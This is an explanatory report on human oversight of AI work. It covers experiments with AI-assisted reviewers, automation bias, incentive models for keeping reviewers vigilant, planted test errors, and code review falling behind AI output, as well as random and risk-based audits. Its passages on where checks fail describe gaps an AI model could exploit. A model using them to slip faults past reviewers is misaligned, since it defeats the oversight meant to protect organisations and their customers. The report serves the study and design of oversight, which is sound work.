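A separate test of the product checker allows a rough estimate of how many scenes in the 60 ads were faulty. On 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output, the checker flagged 26 of the 29 faulty scenes and 30 of the 91 good ones. It flagged 68% of the scenes in the ads. If its error rates were the same there, about 62% of those scenes were faulty. In every 100 scenes, it would have flagged about 56 of the 62 faulty ones and 12 of the 38 good ones, which adds up to the observed 68. Reviewers with AI help would then have marked about the right number of scenes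 as faulty, and reviewers without it would have missed more than half of the faults.

But the test left out scenes the labellers disagreed on, which were probably the hardest. If the checker wrongly flagged half of the good scenes in practice, only about 45% would be faulty. That is still well above 26%, so the reviewers without help probably did miss many faults. An error rate that high would also mean that the reviewers with help marked many good scenes as wrong.

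The findings may also have kept one reviewer's attention from fading. This reviewer saw the ads twice, once without the findings and once with them. Without them, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, and the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With them, the share of scenes marked in those ads stayed between 50% and 61%. The other reviewer who worked without the findings showed no such decline.

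The AI was much less useful for checking the script. Reviewers marked a script problem in 88 reviews, and the AI checker had found nothing wrong in 60 of them. If the company had let reviewers skip the question whenever the AI found nothing, it would have lost most of these reports. Agarwaal and colleagues therefore still ask reviewers every question, which limits how much time the AI can save.

### Earlier experiments with chat, critiques and debate

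The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues used a method called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then score the answers. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice tests with known answers, so they didn't need experts to score them.

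Participants could question a chatbot in any way they liked. In one task, they answered specialised exam questions. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. With the chatbot's help, participants scored about ten points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The story task shows that people judged better in a few minutes with help, but it doesn't show that they finished sooner, because the time was fixed.

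The experiment was small, with five people and 100 questions for each task. The researchers also excluded one person from each group's results for doing too well without help. The person excluded from the exam task scored 84%, compared with 57% for the other four. On the stories, the figures were 89% and 49%. Excluding them fits the method, which requires participants who lack something the model can supply. But both scored higher without help than the model did at its best, so the reported gains apply to reviewers who were weaker than the AI.

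Later work on critiques and debate produced mixed results, some of which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues reviewed in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). After Saunders and colleagues' work on critiques of summaries, McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT by itself. On accuracy alone, there was little reason to keep the human reviewer.

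Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In a second experiment, two-turn debate didn't help either. Michael and colleagues reported a benefit from debate in 2023. Jain and colleagues conclude from these studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The same year, Kenton and colleagues studied weak language models as judges of stronger ones. Experiments with models as judges are much cheaper, but they can't measure how much human time a debate takes.

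### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, combined people and AI differently. Their task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes as evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that gave this verdict as its confidence. If confidence was above 62%, they kept the AI's answer. Otherwise, several people rated the sentence and the majority decided.

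| Who decided | Accuracy on 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI alone | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences, or 15% of the total, went to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. People were worse than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they judged only the sentences on which they were better. This works only if the AI is less accurate when it is less confident. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they report results for, so it may work less well on new ones.

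The experiments were designed to measure accuracy, but the raters' pace gives a rough idea of the time needed. In the first experiment, people gave about 25 ratings an hour, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. At that rate, rating all 1,918 sentences takes about 420 hours. With the AI's evidence, people rated harder sentences, giving about 15 ratings an hour and 6.4 ratings per sentence, so rating the 280 uncertain sentences takes about 120 hours. Nearly all of the saving comes from people not having to rate the other sentences. These figures don't show whether the evidence made any single judgement faster.

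No person checks the other 1,638 sentences, because the AI was confident in its answers, but it gets about 125 of them wrong. These errors are roughly three quarters of all that remain in the most accurate arrangement, and the human raters can't reduce them by working more carefully.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show the people who rate the uncertain sentences. They compared nine forms of help with no help at all, using different raters for each. The only form that clearly improved accuracy showed search results and selected quotes but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. It raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

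When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict scored 86%, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only the evidence and 71.3% for those without help. But when the AI was wrong, raters who saw all three did significantly worse than those without help, which cancelled out the benefit. Raters who saw only the evidence did no worse in these cases, scoring 64.0% compared with 61.5% without help. A useful quote can still lead a person to the right answer when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

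In the court experiment, accuracy rose even though the assistant showed its verdicts, which were right about 93% of the time. On the uncertain sentences, the fact-checker was right only about 60% of the time, so a rater who trusted its verdict would often be wrong. An organisation that sends only uncertain cases to people is choosing the cases where the AI's verdict is least reliable. It should probably hide the verdict on those cases, even if showing it works well on ordinary ones.

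One version of the AI help gave raters a full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't, much like a short debate. Raters didn't over-rely on it, but it didn't improve their accuracy either. It was twice as long as the next-longest version, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored it. This was a weak test of debate. In theory, a debate judge has to settle only one small dispute, but these raters had to read both arguments in full. The model also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

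As raters gained practice, evidence stopped making a clear difference to their accuracy. In a later round, people without help rated 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. Showing raters the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% result, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In the later round, sending the uncertain sentences to practised raters without help gave 90.3% accuracy.

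### When accuracy rose and time fell together

Of these experiments, only the court study measured both accuracy and time against a group without AI and found that both improved. Each recommendation in that study came with a passage of evidence that a law student could read in seconds, whereas people reporting illegal posts had to judge a legal argument. Anthropic's testers saw only the command, with no evidence that it was safe, and they approved most of the dangerous commands.

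The court's questions were also narrow, and most required finding a particular fact in a file of limited length. The ad reviewers had to compare every detail of a moving product with a set of photographs, then answer questions about the script and captions. AI findings gave them more to look at and vote on, so their reviews took longer. If the additional faults they marked were real, the company got better oversight, which may be worth the extra human time.

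The assistant was also more accurate than the people it helped. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the assistant was more accurate than most participants, but the fact-checker was not more accurate than the raters who judged its uncertain sentences. Those raters benefited only from evidence they could interpret for themselves. An assistant that is less accurate than its user can still reduce the searching the user has to do, but its conclusions are likely to mislead.

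This last condition weakens the case for keeping a person involved. In the court experiment, the assistant alone got about 93% of requirements right and the students using it got about 94%, a difference that could be chance. Using the assistant without a reviewer would have saved all of the human time and lowered accuracy by perhaps one percentage point. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Jain and colleagues, reviewed many experiments and likewise found that people find it harder to add value when the AI performs better on its own.

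The stronger reason to keep the attorney is that someone has to be accountable for the judgment. A debtor whose wages the court has seized can ask why, and an attorney who has read the cited passage can explain the decision without having to trust the AI's recommendation. Citations help with both kinds of accountability if the attorney reads them. The experiment recorded decisions and times, but these don't show whether attorneys did so, because an attorney who accepted a correct recommendation without opening the file would have reached the same right answer faster.

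The time saved is also modest compared with the amount of work AI agents produce. In the earlier example, reviewers had time to judge only 360 of 10,000 agent actions carefully each week. If help like the court assistant's cut the time per action by 25.9%, they could judge about 486, still less than 5% of the total. Many of those judgements, such as whether a code change is safe, can't be settled by a single cited passage.

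## Do people keep checking when the AI is usually right?

Reviewers who rarely find an error have little reason to keep looking for one. In an experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, eighty undergraduates each flew eight short trials on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

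The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, announcing nothing on six and recommending the wrong response on the other six. Students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map did not. Even so, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

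Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. Students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the bias here.

The aid still improved their overall score, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it didn't. The aid was therefore worth having unless mistakes on those 12 events mattered nearly twice as much as mistakes on the others. Such mistakes may matter more when people review AI work, because reviewers are there to catch what the AI gets wrong.

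People can give an AI's predictions too little weight, as hundreds of radiologists did in a study described in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. On average, they did no better with an AI tool, although the tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people respond too little to AI predictions, yet still put in less effort when the AI is confident.

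### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School explain the loss of effort as a problem of incentives. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), they argue that paying people to stay vigilant gets more expensive as AI errors get rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a model that includes this result as a special case.

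An employer gives a worker tasks with an AI answer attached. The AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort level e, which the employer can't observe and which costs the worker c(e). If the AI has made an error, the worker corrects it with probability q(e). The finished work is therefore right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

A worker who submits the AI's answer without any effort is right with probability 1 − p. In the model, workers know p and care only about pay and effort, and the employer can't fine them.

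Suppose the employer pays R for each correct answer. A little more effort raises the worker's expected pay by R × p × q′(e) and costs c′(e), where the dashes mark the change from one more unit of effort. The worker stops when the two are equal, so sustaining a given level of effort requires

R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)).

If errors become ten times rarer, the payment has to be ten times larger.

A simplified version makes the arithmetic easier to see. Suppose a check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and always finds an error if there is one. If the employer rewards the reviewer only for finding an error, the reward must be at least $1 divided by the error rate:

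| AI error rate | Minimum reward per error found |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

In this version, the employer pays the $1,000 only when a check finds an error, which happens once in a thousand checks, so each check costs $1 on average. The cost is higher in the full model, because the employer can see whether the finished work is right but not whether the person corrected it. It therefore has to pay the reward for every correct answer, including the 999 in 1,000 that needed no correction. At this 0.1% error rate, it pays about $1,000 per task for $1 of effort.

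Yin and colleagues proved that more complicated payment rules don't avoid this if they depend only on the accuracy of the finished work. For a fixed number of tasks, the payment still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, though possibly much more slowly. The proof doesn't cover paying only for genuine corrections, which an employer could do by keeping the AI's original answers. But someone would have to verify those corrections, and the reviewer's income would be erratic. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who checks 1,000 items would have a 37% chance of earning nothing.

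Bastani and Cachon's model leaves out professional pride and concern for the people affected. Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, says professional norms alone probably can't sustain attention when errors are rare. It says a rational firm might respond by adopting less AI, accepting the AI's occasional failures, or using a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

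Their preferred remedy is AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, and the errors could be anywhere. In the simplified version, finding them takes $10,000 of effort and a reward of $100 per error. If 90 of the errors instead fall among 500 tasks of a recognisable kind, the error rate there is 18%, so a reward of about $5.60 per error is enough. Checking those tasks takes $500 of effort and finds all 90 errors, but the other ten are missed. Cachon calls knowing when to leave a task to the AI a "third skill", beyond reviewing its work and fixing it.

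### Does accountability make people check more?

An employer can also hold reviewers accountable for errors they miss. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) summarises experiments with students and airline pilots. Participants who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation's output more and made fewer errors.

A study of pilots gives only limited evidence that holding people accountable makes them check more. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would have to answer for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern in a later analysis. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more,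 without one causing the other. Professional pilots also already have a great deal to answer for, so an experimenter's instructions may add little.

Holding students accountable had a clearer effect. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance. The experiment was small, and both aids were far less reliable than an AI system that people are tempted to stop checking. In a thesis, Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance, but warns that it is unclear how far earlier research on accountability applies to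 automation.

Together, these results suggest that accountability can raise effort, particularly when people accept it as their own. When errors are rare, it matters how accountability does this, because a fine for missing an error would have to be very large, as would a reward for finding one. If a check takes $1 worth of effort and the AI errs once in 100,000 cases, the fine would have to be at least $100,000 to make checking worthwhile, which most reviewers couldn't pay.

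Having to explain their decisions gives reviewers a reason to check the AI's work even if it is rarely wrong. If a manager asks reviewers to justify a random 5% of their approvals, a reviewer who approves without reading runs the same risk of embarrassment whether the AI is wrong once in ten cases or once in 100,000. Comprehension audits also choose some of their cases at random. But if accountability works by making people read what they approve, it uses up some of the time the AI saved.

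### Time saved and errors let through

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a way to weigh this time against its benefits. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat. The paper is an unreviewed October 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, who wrote it with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude.

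Lijo compares work done with and without AI by measuring both the average time per task and the share of finished tasks that still contain an error. If AI saves time but lets more errors through, the break-even cost of an error is

time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task.

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. It is then worth using only if fixing an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours. Lijo applies this break-even calculation to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants with AI and some training took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without AI. The break-even time was about 47 minutes, only a little longer than the task itself.

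Lijo also models how long a sensible reviewer should check. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and finding it takes κ minutes on average, with the same chance of success in every minute spent looking. Repairing an error takes R minutes if the reviewer finds it, and it costs c minutes later if nobody does. After V minutes without finding anything, the chance that the draft had an error which the reviewer has missed is q × e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking finds it with 1/κ of that probability and saves c − R. The reviewer should therefore stop when the chance of a missed error has fallen to

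q† = κ / (c − R).

This takes V = κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, or no time at all if q is already below q†. With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 0.85%:

| AI error rate | Best checking time per draft | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

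Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes until checking stops being worthwhile. Above the 0.85% threshold, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer responds by checking less. On this account, checking less as an AI improves can be reasonable.

The algebra is correct, but the logarithm depends on the assumption that every minute of searching is equally productive. Lijo reports that the logarithm does not hold under other search patterns. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, the share of errors missed also changes slightly with q. The model allows only one serious error per draft and no false alarms.

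A more robust result is that reviewers who overrate the AI save time but let more errors through. If the true error rate is 10%, a reviewer who believes it is 1% checks for less than a minute and lets errors through in 8.5% of drafts. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time saved on repairs, but loses about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

The model also assumes that reviewers count all the time lost to a missed error as their own loss, which Bastani and Cachon's workers don't. Suppose the reviewer bears only a tenth of that loss, or 60 minutes. The threshold for checking rises to 5 ÷ (60 − 10) = 10%, so at an error rate of 10% the reviewer gains nothing by checking. Full accountability would add 12.3 minutes of checking per draft and cut the errors getting through from 10% to 0.85%. The organisation would benefit, since the total time spent or lost per draft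 would fall from 60 minutes to about 18, but the reviewer would work longer.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers but not on people. A Claude model was given an error rate for the drafter and then checked financial figures in the drafts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the nine figures or the equivalent of all nine, rather than adjusting its effort gradually as the formula predicts. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% and the true rate was 30%, wrong figures remained in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. An automated check that uses an outdated error rate could fail in the same way.

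Deciding that an AI no longer needs checking also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At ten minutes each, that is about 59 hours, nearly a full week's work for the reviewers in the earlier example of 10,000 agent actions. The organisation would have to repeat the audit for each new version of the AI system.

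### Planting test errors

Yin and colleagues recommend that the employer replace the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct it. The employer then no longer has to rely on the bonus for real errors to keep reviewers checking. In the simplified version, the employer can plant errors in 5% of tasks and offer $20 for each one found, however rare real errors are. This costs the employer an average of $1 per check. Because the employer already knows the right answers to these tasks, it avoids the expensive verification needed to reward real corrections.

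In simulations with survey and protein data, planting errors and better selecting which items to label together cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 70–80%. But the simulated workers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so the result doesn't show how real reviewers would behave.

Planted errors take up review time. If reviewers have 60 hours a week, enough to judge 360 actions carefully, and 5% of those actions are tests, they spend three hours on 18 actions that nobody intended to carry out. The company also has to prepare the tests and make sure no planted error reaches a customer.

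Planting errors lets the company estimate its reviewers' miss rate, which it can't do from ordinary review logs. If reviewers miss four of 18 planted errors in a week, the estimated miss rate is 22%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 48%. Four weeks with the same result would narrow that range to about 13–34%.

The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which reviewers can't easily recognise as tests. But a company can reuse only the mistakes someone caught, so its tests will underrepresent the kinds its reviewers always miss. Reviewers who expect frequent errors may also object more readily, which would catch more bad work but raise the false alarm rate.

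### Rotating reviewers and removing the AI

Rotating people between reviewing and other work addresses the decline in attention over a session, but that decline explained only a small part of what Anthropic's testers missed. A rested reviewer still has the same small chance of finding an error, so rotation does not resolve the contracting paradox.

A different kind of rotation has people do some of the work without AI. The Wharton account of human-AI teams mentions periodically removing AI access to keep skills sharp. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much of this might be necessary. In the model, skill fades at rate γ on cases left to the AI and grows at rate φ when a person works on a case that the AI gets wrong. If the AI fails on a share π of cases, people must work on at least this share of all cases to keep their skill constant:

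γ / (φπ + γ).

Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget, so φ is 10γ. They must then work on 50% of cases when the AI fails on 10%, 91% when it fails on 1%, and 99% when it fails on 0.1%. Rotation on that scale would eliminate nearly all of the time saved.

These high figures result largely from the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. According to the paper, if checking a correct answer teaches even a tenth as much as diagnosing a failure, the share needed at a failure rate of 0.1% drops from 99% to about 50%. The requirement still rises as the AI improves, but far less steeply. Organisations would need to measure how much their staff learn from ordinary cases before deciding how often to take the AI away.

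### Fewer but weightier decisions

Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending people only the cases on which the AI is uncertain, as Jain and colleagues did with fact-checking. This raises the error rate among the cases people see without planting errors. Jain and colleagues' AI was wrong on 12% of all sentences but on nearly 40% of the uncertain ones, so in the simplified version the reward required for checking falls from about $8 per error found to about $2.50. Sending people whole plans instead of individual commands also gives them fewer decisions, with more at stake in each.

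Of these remedies, only automating the cases where the AI is confident reduces the time people spend. It can also improve accountability for the cases people still review, since a reviewer with ten minutes per decision can give reasons for it. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the AI's prediction on the remaining cases added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident ones, so most of the gain comes from choosing the right cases to automate.

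Some of the AI's confident answers will still be wrong, as 7.6% were in Jain and colleagues' experiment. An organisation can discover these errors only by having people check a random sample of confident answers, which is the tedious work the arrangement was meant to avoid. At an error rate of 7.6%, people would find seven or eight errors in 100 random checks. At 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one.

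## Does the saved time last as the volume of AI work grows?

Total human review time is the number of items people review multiplied by the minutes they spend on each. Help like the court assistant's, which cut the time per requirement by about 26%, reduces only the minutes per item. If the number of cases then doubled, staff would need about 48% more time than before they had the assistant (2 × 0.74 = 1.48). An increase in cases of about 35% would cancel the saving.

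Software companies are more exposed to this than courts, because the tools that speed up their reviewing also speed up their writing. A company with too much to review can leave some of it unreviewed, so its total review time is

T = N × r × m,

where N is the number of items, r is the share that people review, and m is the minutes per reviewed item. When N rises, the company can hold T steady only by lowering r or m. A good critique lowers m, but so does skimming.

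### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Each active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

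Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it now had 310. By these percentages, people reviewed about 211 of them, up from 89, and commented on about 65, up from 39. The number that no other person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

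Reviewers would have had to spend less than half as long on each change to keep their total time constant. The study didn't record the minutes, but it found that the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and had nothing to add. Growth this fast also quickly cancels any one-off saving. If the volume had risen at a steady rate, a 26% cut in the minutes per review would have offset less than four months of growth.

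Changes that got a full review waited longer. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size that month. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays still fell, mostly because more changes didn't have to wait for a full review.

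He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-authored change, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing more faults.

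These results are fair evidence for automated approval, since the company stopped reviewing many changes by hand without visible damage. But people can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and these measures don't capture outages, security holes or code that is hard to maintain. The company also had unusually good conditions for adopting AI, including unlimited spending on the tools, and the review figures have no comparison group.

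### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for similar changes in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Between the two periods, the typical regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700.

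People other than the author reviewed close to 80% of merged changes with no detected AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. For changes with detected AI use, the monthly review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Detection relies on traces such as a tool's signature in the commit, and many tools leave none, so some changes with no detected AI use probably did involve AI.

The 8.1-point gap almost disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes. With that weighting, the two rates for June 2026 were 78.1% and 78.2%. To see how this can happen, suppose two projects have the same number of contributors, and neither treats changes made with AI differently. The first reviews 80% of its changes and has 900 without AI and 100 with it. The second reviews 60% and has 100 without AI and 300 with it. Across both projects,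 people reviewed 78% of the changes without AI and 65% of those with it. Averaging the two projects' rates gives 70% for both kinds.

So reviewers in a typical project don't appear to neglect AI changes. The unweighted figure is still the relevant one for volume, because it measures how much AI work was accepted without a second person reading it.

Bulk submitters affected the overall human review rate more than the AI gap did. Bodkin and colleagues set aside 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, usually with the help of automation. These accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of their changes that anyone reviewed fell from about half to 20% in June 2026. With these accounts included, the overall human review rate fell from about 76% in January 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Part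 of the decline comes from repositories that became active during that period. In repositories active throughout, the rate for bulk submitters fell less, to around 40%.

Other studies of open-source projects found much less review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories had no recorded review, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The studies chose their projects differently, which probably explains some of the difference from Bodkin and colleagues' figures.

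### Why fewer comments need not mean less care

Bodkin and colleagues also counted reviewers' comments on particular lines of code and found about four per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with detected AI use and 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

Much of the fall in comments per line comes from changes getting longer. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Comments per change fell much less, by about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, both with and without detected AI use. The line count also includes automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read line by line.

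Reviewers can also have good reasons to comment less. Automated reviewers and tests may already have caught the misspelt names and missing checks that people used to point out, or the author may have asked an AI system to fix them before submitting the change. A reviewer can also read every line and approve the change without commenting, or raise a problem in a meeting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* makes the same point about changes with no recorded review. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes attracted about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, which doesn't suggest that reviewers approved them without scrutiny.

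On the other hand, a change of 770 lines takes longer to understand than one of 370, and nothing in these data shows that reviewers took longer. The comment rate doesn't show whether they were careless, but it can help auditors decide which teams to examine first, as Bodkin and colleagues propose. They give a fictional example in which a team's output triples while its comments per line fall. All of its changes pass review on time, but when the auditors question the team, nobody knows that its software can promote failed experiments.

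### When review becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company expects people to stop writing code once AI writes it as well as they do, and to spend their time reviewing instead. If they can't review as fast as Claude writes, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

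This is a conditional forecast. If the engineers had spent an hour a day reading each other's code in 2024, they would need eight hours a day to read the new amount at the same pace. To finish in an hour, they would have to read eight times as fast, but the court assistant made reviewers only about 1.35 times as fast. However, Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in useful work, and some of the extra lines may need little attention.

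Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service. These bugs had got past whatever checks were in use at the time, so the result is good evidence for adding automated review, but weaker evidence for dropping human review, because the test didn't include faults that people had caught and the Claude reviewer might have missed.

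### Checking a random sample

An organisation can stop its effort from growing with volume by reviewing a fixed number of items chosen at random. Suppose a share f of its work is faulty. One randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

This formula doesn't depend on the total number of items, provided that number is much larger than the sample. A 99% chance of finding a fault requires n to be at least ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f), or about 4.6 / f when f is small.

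| Share of work that is faulty | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation for their comprehension audits, which look for teams that can't explain their own work. If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail, 17 audits are enough, whether the company produces a thousand contributions or a hundred thousand. They estimate about 45 auditor hours per audit, so 17 audits would take about 765 hours. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the same confidence would require 4,603 audits, which would take more than 200,000 hours. Even if each check took only ten minutes, the reviewers in the earlier example, who have 60 hours a week, would need nearly 13 weeks.

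The formula also assumes that every audit detects a failure if there is one. If auditors recognise only 60% of failures, 29 audits are needed instead of 17. Choosing several contributions from the same team also weakens the result, because they are likely to share the same problem. Even after 17 audits without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.

Checking a fixed number of randomly chosen actions keeps the effort constant, but the harm still grows with volume. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's actions are faulty and reviewers check 360 at random each week. They have about a 30% chance of finding at least one faulty action in a given week, whether the agent takes 10,000 actions or 100,000. But the number of faulty actions that go ahead each week rises from about ten at the lower volume to about 100 at the higher.

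Random samples are therefore good for finding widespread failures, such as a team's habit of approving code it hasn't read, which the company can correct everywhere. But they will usually miss a rare, serious failure, such as a command that deletes a customer database.

### Reviewing the riskiest items first

When failures are rare, it helps to give each action a risk score and review those with the highest scores. Suppose ten of 10,000 weekly actions are faulty and reviewers have time to check 360. A random sample of 360 will contain a faulty action about once every three weeks. If a risk score places eight of the ten among its top 360, careful reviewers will find eight every week.

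If the risk score rates a certain kind of fault as safe, reviewers who check only the actions it rates riskiest will never see that fault, however long they continue. They will eventually find it if they also check some of the other actions at random. Each week, they could spend 50 of their 60 hours on the 300 riskiest actions and the other ten on 60 actions chosen at random from the rest. Over 13 weeks, that makes 780 random checks, which have a 99% chance of revealing a fault that affects at least 0.6% of the actions the score rated as safer.

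Bodkin and colleagues would also combine the two methods, but they want auditors to report the results separately. Work chosen because it looked risky will fail more often than usual, so pooling the results would exaggerate the company's failure rate. If the risk score became better at finding failures, the quality of the work could also appear to decline.

Deciding which actions count as risky is harder. Many systems use the AI's own uncertainty, as Jain and colleagues did for fact-checking, but an agent can be confident about an action that would be disastrous if wrong. In an opinion letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests that banks also consider the effect on the customer, the money at stake and whether they can reverse the action. A large transfer to a new recipient might then need a human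 decision even when the agent is confident, while assembling documents might not.

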